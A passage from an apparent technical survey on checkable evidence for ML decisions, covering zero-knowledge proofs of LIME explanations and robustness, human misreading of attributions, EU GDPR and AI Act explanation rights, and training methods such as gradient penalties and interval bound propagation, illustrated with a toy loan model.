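*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies the same cryptographic tools to LIME. The provider commits to the model's weights and can also commit to LIME's settings. To stop the provider from rerunning LIME until it gets a convenient explanation, the customer and the provider each contribute a random number, and the sum determines the samples. The proof shows that the provider scored those samples with the committed model and fitted the linear model correctly.

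| System | What it proves | Largest network tested | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Fairness radius for one person | 10 hidden nodes | 1.2 minutes (German credit) | Seconds | 43.5 KB (German credit) |
| ExpProof | Correct LIME explanation | 32 hidden nodes | Up to 1.5 minutes | Up to 0.12 seconds | Up to 13 KB |
| PANDA | Robustness at one input | 2.9 million parameters | 3.8 minutes (ReLU) | 9.6 seconds | 17 MB |

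The times come from different computers and tasks. The ExpProof figures are for 300 LIME samples, compared with the 5,000 that LIME's standard software draws. On a small network from the FairProof tests, PANDA took 35 seconds to produce a proof, about half the time FairProof took.

PANDA's figures come from versions of the underlying protocols that are not zero-knowledge, which Zhong and colleagues used for simplicity. They estimate that zero-knowledge versions would take only a small constant factor longer. PANDA also rounds the model's numbers, and its guarantee covers the rounded model. In tests, it confirmed every claim that the ordinary verifier had proved, but the team has no proof that rounding is always harmless. PANDA hides the model's weights but not its architecture.

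Proofs about a whole model can cover even larger networks. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) report a fairness proof that took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. But the proof concerns the model's overall fairness, so it would not settle a complaint about one decision.

ExpProof also tests a variant called BorderLIME, which uses a robustness radius to improve the explanation. When a person is far from the decision boundary, all of LIME's samples may get the same decision and reveal little about what would change it. BorderLIME searches outward from the person in several random directions until the decision changes, then explains the nearest point where it does. Each step is as long as that radius, the smallest distance over which the model's decisions are stable, so that the search does not skip over a boundary. Proving the result took 4.85 minutes, compared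 with 1.17 for ordinary LIME.

That step length is a problem for a lender with applicants very close to its cut-off, because the smallest stable distance is then almost zero. Yadav and colleagues chose the step length in their experiments by trial and error, so it had no guarantee.

ExpProof removes much of the provider's freedom to pick an explanation after seeing the application. It does not stop the provider from corrupting the model before committing to it. Preventing that would require a further proof about training. ExpProof also does not correct LIME's limitations, such as the misleading zero that LIME with a narrow kernel gives B's postcode.

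A commitment also works only if everyone checks against the same published string. Otherwise, a lender could commit to one model for some customers and another for the rest. FairProof and ExpProof tie each decision to the committed model, so customers can check that the model in the proof is the one used in their case.

### What each check requires

The table lists what an outsider needs to check each kind of evidence, and what the check leaves unsettled.

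| Evidence | Queries | Weights | Commitment | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled LIME or Anchors explanations | None, but many people's decisions | No | No | Accuracy in regions with too few people |
| Nearest changed input | One | No | No | Whether a closer one exists |
| LIME or SHAP values | Enough to recompute them | No | No | Whether the settings and baseline suit the complaint |
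| Robustness certificate or sufficient reason | Some, to compare the weights with the deployed model | Yes | Useful for identifying the model | Whether the verifier is correct |
| Certificate with a checkable proof | As above | Yes | As above | Whether the smaller checker and its solver are correct |
| Zero-knowledge certificate | None | No | Yes | Whether the perturbation set suits the complaint |
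| Zero-knowledge proof of a LIME explanation | None | No | Yes | Whether the explanation is faithful |

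## What affected people, auditors and the law can use

Evidence that an outsider can check must also make sense to the person who receives it, such as an applicant refused a loan, and answer their complaint. Suppose B lives in a listed postcode, so the application is (0.65, 0.3, 1), the score is −0.05 and the lender refuses the loan.

### How people read attributions

Attributions are easy to read, but people often infer things that they do not cover. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Sokol, 2023) found that feature-importance explanations are exceptionally prone to this kind of misinterpretation. Users were appropriately confident about information the explanation contained, but overconfident in their misinterpretations. For example, B might think the SHAP value for postcode is how much a different postcode would change the score.

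Experts make similar mistakes. According to *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that data scientists often misuse interpretability tools and trust the results too much. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) warns that people tend to take SHAP's plots at face value, and that data scientists who have spent a long time on a model are more inclined to accept an explanation that fits what they already believe. Internal auditors who helped build the model may have the same bias.

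Borderline cases like B's may be especially hard to explain. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested how well people understood LIME and SHAP explanations and how well they could then predict the model's decision on a new case. SHAP explanations were significantly harder to understand for inputs close to the decision boundary. Participants predicted the model's behaviour better after also seeing explanations of misclassified and counterfactual cases, especially with LIME. An auditor of B's refusal could therefore look at explanations for similar applicants whom the lender approved.

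People can be satisfied with an explanation they have misread, so satisfaction is weak evidence of understanding. This caution applies to *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), a study designed to measure usability and satisfaction among ten novices and ten experts who used KernelSHAP and two other methods.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Two experiments from 2026 found that explanations changed people's confidence or behaviour without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% with the explanation, although the explanation made them more confident. Participants had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could probably have done better by copying it.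 The test statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people, too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the accuracy figures combine several types of explanation.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) had a larger sample, about 320 people judging by its statistics. Participants saw an AI prediction either alone or with an explanation written by a language model in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. It had a small effect on how often people followed the AI, accounting for about 3% of the variation left after setting aside the study's other factors (partial eta squared = 0.03). People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The explanations were prose, so the results apply only indirectly to a list of SHAP values.

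The format of an explanation may also affect how much people trust it. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared feature importance, rules and counterfactuals in a task on predicting business process outcomes. Counterfactuals produced the highest agreement with the AI, even in the group with low perceived accuracy, where the average agreement score rose from 3.16 to 3.48. In the high-accuracy group, rules produced the highest confidence (4.07, against 3.97 for counterfactuals and 3.61 for feature importance). A sufficient reason also takes the form of a rule, so it might make people more confident whether or not they understand its domain.

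Participants in these studies made decisions with an AI's help, while an auditor looks for faults in the AI. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, which is closer to an auditor's task, the attribution method did not lead people to reject the faulty model.

### Whether people can judge a formal guarantee

A robustness certificate is useful only if its reader can tell whether the guarantee covers their concern. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested a similar skill with signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how a system behaves over time. They showed 62 people a starting position in a capture-the-flag game and a specification written in this language. Participants had to judge whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

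On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were right more than half the time about valid specifications, but less than half the time about those that permitted a loss. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better, with a rank correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score, but they were particularly prone to overconfidence. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable or transparent, and found that none had tested that claim on anyone other than their own authors.

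The experiment did not include robustness certificates, which may be easier to understand. "The decision stays the same if income is wrong by up to 0.05" is much simpler than the formulas in the study, which had 17 to 49 symbols. But people could make a similar mistake with certificates, by taking one that covers errors in income as proof that postcode does not affect the decision. Auditors can guard against this by writing down which changes concern them before they read the certificate.

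### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor.

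Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The information also suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let her see which of her personal data the system used. A complex formula or a full description of every step would not meet this requirement.

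For a credit profile, the judgment allows the national court to accept a statement of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. A robustness certificate could support it by proving that no smaller change of the same kind would have changed the result. Without such a proof, a lender could truthfully tell B, who was refused, that an income of 0.95 would have been enough, even though anything above 0.7 would have been.

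An attribution fits the judgment less well. "Equal weighting" is itself a crude attribution, and the Austrian court found it inadequate. A feature can also have a SHAP value of zero even though the model used it, so a lender that relied on SHAP would have to separately list the data it used.

The judgment contains no technical test for whether an explanation matches the model. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose its formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same rule over a year, so that the customer could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not make these disclosures a minimum requirement. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must disclose the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot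 rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret.

The GDPR also lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their tasks. An authority could argue that this includes a model's weights, which would let it run a verifier. The refused customer would then rely on the authority's findings instead of checking the proof herself.

### Explanation and robustness under the AI Act

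The EU's AI Act has separate provisions for explanations and robustness. Article 86, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. If such a decision affects someone legally or in a similarly significant way, and they believe this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

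Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion article published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that this right may add little in practice to the GDPR's. Article 86 could still help someone whose loan officer made the final decision after seeing a score, since the GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated processing.

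Attributions and certificates describe only the model, so they cannot show what role the score played in the loan officer's decision. To explain the "main elements" of the decision, a lender could try an attribution, a sufficient reason or a counterfactual, and Article 86 does not specify which. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. By that standard, a list of SHAP values would need at least a stated baseline and the applicant's distance from the cut-off.

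Article 15 of the AI Act (also on the AI Act Service Desk) requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and their security measures must, where appropriate, address adversarial examples. A certificate can show that decisions stay the same under specified errors, but the article does not specify which perturbations, what radius or what share of inputs to certify. It also allows other ways to achieve robustness, such as backup systems, and requires the Commission to encourage the development of measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

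The table compares the three provisions with each kind of evidence. None of the provisions names these methods, so the entries are interpretations of their text.

| Provision | Attribution | Counterfactual | Sufficient reason | Robustness certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Incomplete, since a feature the model used can get zero | A court may accept it | Names features but not the change needed | Can support a counterfactual |
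| AI Act, Article 86 | Could give the main elements | Could help to challenge the decision | Could give the main elements | Unlikely to be enough |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not evidence of robustness | Can reveal a weakness | Covers one decision | Relevant, but no radius is set |

The two AI Act articles also have different start dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 15 to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these include systems for credit assessment.

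The regulation did not postpone Article 86, so on its face that right has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that the right has no effect before then.

The regulation also exempts systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private lender that never significantly changed its model could remain exempt from Article 15 indefinitely, and perhaps from Article 86.

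### What the refused applicant could learn

The refused B could receive very different answers from the same model:

| Evidence | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, baseline (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0 |
| SHAP, baseline (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.15 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| SHAP, with applicant A as the baseline | −0.15 | 0 | −0.3 |
| LIME coefficient, narrow kernel | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Value that would earn approval on its own | Above 0.7 | Below 0.275 | Unlisted |
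| Part of the sufficient reason? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the baseline (0.5, 0.5, 1), no feature counts against B, because the baseline applicant has a lower score than B. These SHAP values are correct, but they do not explain why B was refused. Using applicant A as the baseline gives B two reasons, income and postcode. Debt gets a SHAP value of zero because A and B owe the same amount, although it is the feature B would need to change least to be approved.

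The LIME coefficients are more useful to B if the lender also discloses the score and the cut-off. B's score is 0.05 short. By dividing this shortfall by each coefficient, B can work out that an extra 0.05 of income or 0.025 less debt would bring the score to zero, and anything beyond that would earn approval. This calculation works because the score is linear over these small changes.

The counterfactuals give the same thresholds directly, but the lender can choose which counterfactuals to report. A lender that mentioned only income and debt would give B accurate advice on how to get the loan while hiding the role of postcode. This would probably not meet the Court of Justice's requirement that people can see which of their data the system used. Telling B about the postcode would not settle whether the lender may lawfully use it.

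Changing any one of the three features can reverse the refusal, so over the whole domain the only sufficient reason contains all three, whatever order the lender tries freeing them in. The lender therefore cannot use the sufficient reason to hide the postcode. However, B cannot learn from it that the refusal was narrow.

A certificate would help most if B suspected a mistake in the lender's records. If only income could be wrong, and by no more than 0.05, a certificate can prove that correcting it would not lead to approval. But if B's true income were 0.73, the score would be 0.03 and the lender would approve the loan. B would then have a strong reason to use the GDPR right to have inaccurate data corrected.

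## Training a model for both robustness and sound explanations

The certificates and explanations described so far come from a model that has already been trained. A developer can also prepare for an audit during training by adding terms to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. One term, from research on explanations, penalises gradients with respect to features that should not matter. Another, from research on verification, penalises the worst-case loss over a set of perturbed inputs.

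### Penalising the gradients of irrelevant features

In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a way to train networks to be right for the right reasons. A person marks the features that the network should ignore, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, and training minimises

task loss + λ · Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the marked features and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output changes with feature i at a training example.

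Suppose the lender marks postcode as irrelevant. For applicants A and B, the second node of the lender's model is off, so the gradient for postcode and the penalty are both 0. But B would lose the loan by moving to a listed postcode.

Applicants from listed postcodes would add to the penalty. At (0.65, 0.3, 1), for example, the postcode gradient is −1. But training can bring such gradients down to 0 without removing the effect of postcode. Imagine a "step lender" with the score

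f = x1 − x2 − 0.1 − s(x3), where s(x3) = 1.5 ReLU(x3 − 0.4) − 1.5 ReLU(x3 − 0.6)

The step s is 0 for flags up to 0.4, rises to 0.3 between 0.4 and 0.6, and stays at 0.3 above that. Real flags are 0 or 1, where the step is flat, so the penalty is 0 for every real applicant. A listed postcode still lowers any applicant's score by 0.3, so B's score still falls from 0.25 to −0.05.

### Certified training and its cost

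Certified training minimises a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss over a perturbation set. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bound propagation (IBP) as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) sets out the usual form, in which IBP computes a lower bound on the gap between the correct class's output and each of the others. For the lender, this is a lower bound on the score of someone who should get the loan.

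If the postcode flag can take any value from 0 to 1, IBP puts B's score between −0.05 and 0.25. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−f)), B's ordinary loss is 0.58 and its worst-case loss is 0.72. Training can reduce the worst-case loss by weakening the effect of postcode, even though the postcode gradient at B is 0.

Certified training is also limited, because it considers only the perturbation sets around the training examples. Suppose B were the only training example. Once the postcode weight in the second node fell from 1 to 0.7, the flag could no longer affect B's score, so reducing the weight further would not lower the worst-case loss. But someone with an income of 0.7 and a debt of 0.5 would still score 0.1 in an unlisted postcode and −0.1 in a listed one.

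The networks also tend to lose accuracy, partly because the limits used in training are loose. For the step lender, IBP treats the two halves of the step as if the flag could differ between them, so it puts B's lowest score at −0.65, when the true minimum is −0.05. Training then shrinks weights to avoid a worst case that cannot happen. This does little harm if only an irrelevant feature varies, but ordinary certified training lets every feature vary, so it also shrinks weights that help the network classify correctly. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025), which applies certified training to a different kind of network, also reports some loss of baseline performance and describes this as in line with results for other architectures.

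Adversarial training replaces the guaranteed bound with a search. For each training example, projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a changed input with a high loss, and the network trains on the result. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) reports results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network classified 95.3% of test images correctly but none under attack, while an adversarially trained network classified 87.3% correctly and 44.1% under attack. The 44.1% is not a certified rate but an upper bound on the share of images a verifier could certify for the second network at the same radius, since the attack found a counterexample for every other image.

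### A loss that combines both terms

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, treat a person's marks as a perturbation set. If a feature is irrelevant, the decision should survive any change to it. Their combined loss for one training example is

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · ℓ(f̃(x), y) + λ · Σ mᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

where ℓ is the task loss and y is the correct label. The mask m has a 1 for each feature marked irrelevant and a 0 for each of the others. The worst-case output f̃(x) combines the lowest possible output for the correct class with the highest possible output for every other class, when each marked feature can move by up to κ. The weights α and λ set the importance of the worst-case loss and the gradient penalty.

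Heo and colleagues compare three ways to estimate the worst-case term:

- Averaging adds random noise to the marked features and averages the loss.
- PGD searches for the change to the marked features that raises the loss most, with no guarantee of finding it.
- IBP computes a guaranteed upper limit on the loss.

The paper recommends interval bound propagation (IBP) only for networks with fewer than four layers, because its bounds become too loose in larger ones. Even then, κ starts at 0 and increases gradually during training.

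### Why zero gradients are not enough

The step lender shows that zero gradients at the training examples can leave a large effect elsewhere. Heo and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness of gradient penalties and that developers can avoid it only by making the whole model very smooth.

Their first theorem concerns regression with two features, where x2 is the shortcut. They model the fitted function with a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to possible functions and updates them to match the data. Let ρ measure how quickly these functions typically vary, so that a small ρ means a smooth function. If the gradient for x2 is 0 at every training point, the theorem states that

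f(x1, x2 + δ) − f(x1, x2) ≥ 2δρ · Θ(x1²x2⁶ + δx1²x2⁵)

where Θ leaves out constant factors. On this account, the only way to keep the shortcut's effect small is to reduce ρ. But developers of neural networks usually have no separate smoothness setting for each feature, so they would also smooth the response to useful features.

The inequality can't hold for every dataset, because if all the training values were 0, the fitted function would be 0 everywhere and changing x2 would have no effect. The proof also relies on an approximation. The theorem is therefore better evidence that the problem can occur than of how large it is.

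A separate result in the paper covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU nodes, like the lender's. Even when the marked gradients are 0 at the training examples, the possible change in the output grows with the size of the weights and the distance moved. Weight decay reduces this change but also restricts the rest of the network.

The second theorem gives an upper limit for robust training:

|f(x1, x2 + δ) − f(x1, x2)| ≤ 2CρΔF

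Here Δ is the largest possible change in x2, and F is the largest value of the function. The new quantity, C, measures how much of the shortcut's range the training failed to cover. It is the greatest distance, along x2, from any input to the nearest input where training achieved a low loss. If training achieved a low loss for flags up to 0.6 but none above, C would be 0.4. Better robust training reduces C and the shortcut's effect without making the function smoother.

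The theorem doesn't show that training will achieve a small C, and Heo and colleagues don't measure C in their networks. They illustrate the difference on a toy problem with two features, one of which is a shortcut the network should not use. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary did not depend on the shortcut at each training point but curved between the points. Strong weight decay straightened it. Training with IBP gave a nearly straight boundary without weight decay.

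### Many irrelevant features

Robust training can also fail, especially when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues show this for a linear regression that predicts a number y from D irrelevant features and one relevant feature. In the training data, each irrelevant feature equals y exactly, while the relevant one equals y plus noise with variance 1/K. If training adds random noise with variance 1 to the irrelevant features, the fitted weights are

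1/(D + K) for each irrelevant feature, and K/(D + K) for the relevant one

When K is 10 and there is one irrelevant feature, the regression gives the relevant feature a weight of 0.91. With 1,000 irrelevant features, that weight falls to 0.01. Averaging the 1,000 features largely cancels out their random errors, so the average predicts y very well and the regression relies on it.

The proof applies only to random noise. If every irrelevant feature moved by 1 in the same direction, the prediction for K = 10 and D = 1,000 would change by 0.99, and IBP would calculate this change exactly in a linear model. Heo and colleagues use the result to illustrate a broader concern that worst-case estimates become less reliable as the number of irrelevant features grows. They add the gradient penalty because it acts directly on every marked feature.

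### Results on images with known shortcuts

Heo and colleagues tested the combined loss on three image datasets with known shortcuts:

- Decoy-MNIST places each handwritten digit beside a coloured patch. In training, the colour reveals the correct digit, but in the test images it matches a different one.
- The Plant data show healthy and diseased leaves. Earlier work had found that networks used the background, so the test images have a uniform background.
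- The ISIC data show cancerous and non-cancerous skin lesions. About half of the non-cancerous images include a colourful patch, and none of the cancerous ones do.

The table gives worst-group accuracy as a percentage, averaged over three training runs. This is the lowest accuracy for any group of images, such as non-cancerous lesions without a patch. An average over all the images could hide a failure in the group where the shortcut misleads the network.

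| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| IBP | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |
| PGD | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

Combining the gradient penalty with IBP made by far the largest difference on Decoy-MNIST, where half of each image is irrelevant. To find out why, Heo and colleagues measured the networks' gradients. The gradient penalty alone reduced the typical gradient on the decoy to 0.0023, but it also reduced the gradient on the digit, so the decoy's gradient was still 26% as large as the digit's. With IBP alone, the decoy's gradient was only 5% as large as the digit's, but its typical value was 6.7. Training with both made the decoy's gradient small in absolute terms and relative to the digit's.

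Adding the penalty mattered less on the other datasets. It raised the IBP result on ISIC by one point and lowered the PGD result on Plant from 78.5 to 76.7. Both changes are within the variation between runs, which for the Plant result has a standard deviation of 2.8. The claim that combined methods beat their components on every dataset is therefore too strong.

The Decoy-MNIST result for the gradient penalty is also uncertain. In a separate test of different penalty strengths, the penalty alone never exceeded 36.2%. If that figure is fairer, combining the two terms helps more than the table indicates.

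On ISIC, using both IBP and the penalty raised accuracy on non-cancerous lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 66.6%, but lowered accuracy on cancerous lesions from 79.6% to 68.9%. Worst-group accuracy does not reflect this drop. The ordinary network had probably used the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer, an invalid cue that raised its accuracy on cancerous images. Removing a shortcut can therefore increase the number of missed cancers, and a hospital would need to know this before adopting the new model.

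The trained networks also kept some dependence on the patch. When Heo and colleagues replaced the patch with the average colour of the image, accuracy on these non-cancerous lesions fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for PGD, from 98.5% to 81.6% for IBP, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for IBP with the penalty. The results varied widely between runs, but they all show that a network trained with IBP can still use the shortcut.

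These percentages measure accuracy on test images and are not certified rates. The paper does not report the share of images for which a verifier could prove that the marked features have no effect on the decision, so an auditor would have to run that check separately.

Someone also has to supply the masks. This is easy for a lender that wants to exclude one column of its data, but marking the irrelevant pixels in every photograph takes a lot of work. Developers can automate the marking when the shortcut is easy to recognise, such as a coloured patch. Shortcuts that nobody has noticed have no masks, so this training cannot target them. Marking postcode as irrelevant also doesn't stop a model from using proxies for it.

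On ISIC, training with IBP and the penalty took 3.5 times as long as ordinary training, and PGD with the penalty took 7 times as long, but PGD suits larger networks better. Heo and colleagues used PGD and the penalty to train an 18-layer network on ImageNet photographs with marked backgrounds and objects. The network's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 94.6%, while a measure of how much it relied on the relevant parts of the image rose from 47.9 to 65.0 out of 100. The gradient penalty alone raised this measure only to 52.5 and reduced accuracy to 88.3%.

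### Proving limits on the gradient

The gradient penalty makes the gradient small at training examples, but an auditor may want to know how the gradient changes nearby. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) prove bounds on the gradient over a whole perturbation set.

A network computes its output in a forward pass, from the inputs to the score, and its gradients in a backward pass, from the score to the inputs. Wicker and colleagues replace the numbers in both passes with intervals. For applicant B, suppose income and debt can each move by 0.1 and the postcode flag can take any value from 0 to 1. The calculation goes as follows:

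1. In the forward pass, the first node's value before ReLU lies between 0.15 and 0.55, so the node is always on. The second node's value lies between −0.8 and 0.4, so the node may be on or off.
2. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when its node is on and 0 when it is off. The first node's slope is therefore 1, and the second's lies between 0 and 1.
3. In the backward pass, multiplying these slopes by the weights gives a gradient of exactly 1 for income, between −2 and −1 for debt, and between −1 and 0 for postcode.

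The range for postcode shows an auditor that the gradient, which is zero at B, may not be zero elsewhere in the set. If the flag could move by only 0.1, the second node would be off and the gradient would be exactly (1, −1, 0) throughout the set.

The method also covers changes to the weights, which matters because earlier researchers had altered models to produce misleading explanations while keeping their predictions accurate. When the weights can change, both the weights and the values they multiply are intervals. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and a node's value between 2 and 4, the paper's formula puts the product between 1.6 and 4.4. This is valid but slightly wider than the true range of 1.8 to 4.4. Computing the limits takes about as long as four ordinary forward passes.

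For training, Wicker and colleagues add up the widths of all the gradient ranges and include the total in the loss:

task loss + α · Σ (highest ∂L/∂xᵢ − lowest ∂L/∂xᵢ)

Here L is whichever output or loss the explanation is about. The penalty is 0 only if the gradient is constant over the perturbation set, which means L is linear there. A strong enough penalty over a large enough set turns the network into a linear model. This makes the network easier to explain but reduces its accuracy.

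The team tested the method on six datasets. On the Adult and German credit data, an attacker tried to alter a person's features slightly so that gender would rank among the five most important features. On the image datasets, the attacker tried to move the explanation into a corner of the image. In the main comparisons, only the new training method produced networks with a substantial share of certified explanations. For one network trained on handwritten digits, the team proved that no possible input could move the explanation into a corner.

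| Dataset | Reported loss of test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adult (income) | None |
| German credit | None |
| Handwritten digits | 2% for each 0.01 added to the training radius |
| Chest X-rays | 3% |
| Skin lesions | 5% |
| Blood cells | 20% |

For the blood-cell images, the share of certified explanations rose from 0 to 73%. Wicker and colleagues suggest that more tuning could reduce the loss of accuracy. The approach handled networks with over half a million parameters, but the researchers could not scale it to the image classifier VGG-16. It also did not support pooling or batch normalisation, two types of layer common in image networks.

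### From gradients to SHAP values

Wicker and colleagues certify bounds on gradients, not on LIME or SHAP values. Their bounds carry over to LIME with a narrow kernel, which approximates the gradient of the score where that gradient exists. The same bounds can also constrain SHAP values if the perturbation set is a box that contains both the applicant and the baseline.

Each change in score that a SHAP value averages equals the distance the feature moves from the baseline times the average gradient along the way. The SHAP value must therefore lie between the lowest and highest gradient multiplied by that distance. For applicant A and the baseline (0.5, 0.5, 1), this gives:

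| Feature | Gradient over the box | Distance from baseline | Limits on SHAP value | Exact SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Debt | −2 to −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Postcode | −1 to 0 | −1 | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |

The limits are exact for income but show very little about postcode. Larger networks would usually have much wider ranges over such a big box. The main tests on medical images let each pixel move by only 0.025, too little to reach most baselines.

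A developer could instead put a SHAP value directly into the penalty. If the baseline applicant came from a listed postcode, the penalty would include effects that the gradient misses, such as the step lender's SHAP value of 0.3 for every applicant from an unlisted postcode. Those values would all be 0 if the baseline applicant came from an unlisted postcode. Training would also be slow, because it would require SHAP values for every example.

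Heo and colleagues tried a penalty based on Integrated Gradients, which also depends on a baseline. On Decoy-MNIST, models trained with this penalty had a worst-group accuracy of only 17.6% without PGD and 62.1% with it, compared with 95.8% for the plain gradient penalty with PGD. Results with other Integrated Gradients baselines could differ.

### Training for stable attributions

The idea of training networks to have stable attributions is older than these certificates. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, start from an input x and a nearby input x′, and use Integrated Gradients to divide the change in loss between them among the features. They then minimise

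ℓ(x) + λ · max over x′ of size(IG(x, x′))

where IG(x, x′) is the list of attributions and the size function can take several forms. If the size is the plain sum of the attributions, it equals the change in loss, ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x). With λ = 1, the whole expression becomes the highest loss near x, which is exactly what adversarial training minimises.

Large attributions can cancel out when they are summed. If one feature adds 5 to the loss and another subtracts 5, the sum is 0. The sum of their absolute values is 10, so training with absolute values penalises both effects. If the training roughly approximates the attributions using only the gradient at x, this term becomes a penalty on the input gradient. Adversarial training and gradient penalties are therefore special cases of the same objective. Chen and colleagues prove that, for single-layer networks, training for robust attributions is equivalent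 to training for robust predictions, given an ℓ∞ perturbation set and a common type of loss.

In deeper networks, an attack on photographs of flowers changed the attributions while leaving the prediction the same. For an ordinary network, only 8% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000 after the attack. Adversarial training raised this to 56%, and the version of the new objective that combined the sum and the absolute values raised it to 66%. That version also lowered accuracy on unattacked photographs from 86.8% to 82.4%. These figures cover one kind of attack, and a stronger one might do more damage. Chen and colleagues also found that the training had not reduced the attribution term much, especially in deep networks, and they warn that a robust attribution is not necessarily correct.

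Later methods specify what an attribution map should look like. Singh and colleagues train the model so that the gradient for the correct class resembles the image. They reason that two nearly identical images will have similar gradient maps if each map closely matches its image. On CIFAR-10, this kept 93% of the most important pixels the same under attack, compared with 40% for an ordinary network and 69% with adversarial training. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 89.8%.

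Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, argue that resemblance is a poor goal because attribution can shift away from an object that is darker than its surroundings or when there are bright pixels elsewhere in the image. Their training method concentrates the correct class's attribution on a few pixels and spreads out the attribution for the most likely wrong class. This also assumes what a good explanation looks like. The assumption may suit a photograph of one small object better than an X-ray, where lung disease can affect a large part of the image.

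A tidy map can therefore result from the training objective, so its tidiness is weak evidence that the model uses the right features. Neither rule depends on which pixels are legitimate evidence, so a network that relied on a small, bright hospital tag could satisfy both.

### Networks that output a reason

In 2025, Bassan, Eliav and Gur described self-explaining networks, which output each prediction with a set of features intended as a sufficient reason for it. Besides the usual task loss, the training objective has one term that penalises changes in the prediction when features outside the set change, and another that penalises large sets. During training, the features outside the set can take fixed baseline values, random values or values from an adversarial search.

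This training doesn't prove that the set is sufficient. Suppose such a network approved B's loan and output only income and debt as the reason. Random replacements could miss the mistake, as they can with Anchors, but a verifier would find it in one run. The network's output could still save time, because checking a proposed set takes one run, while the deletion algorithm needs one for every feature. Proving that the set is also minimal would take one more run for each feature in it.

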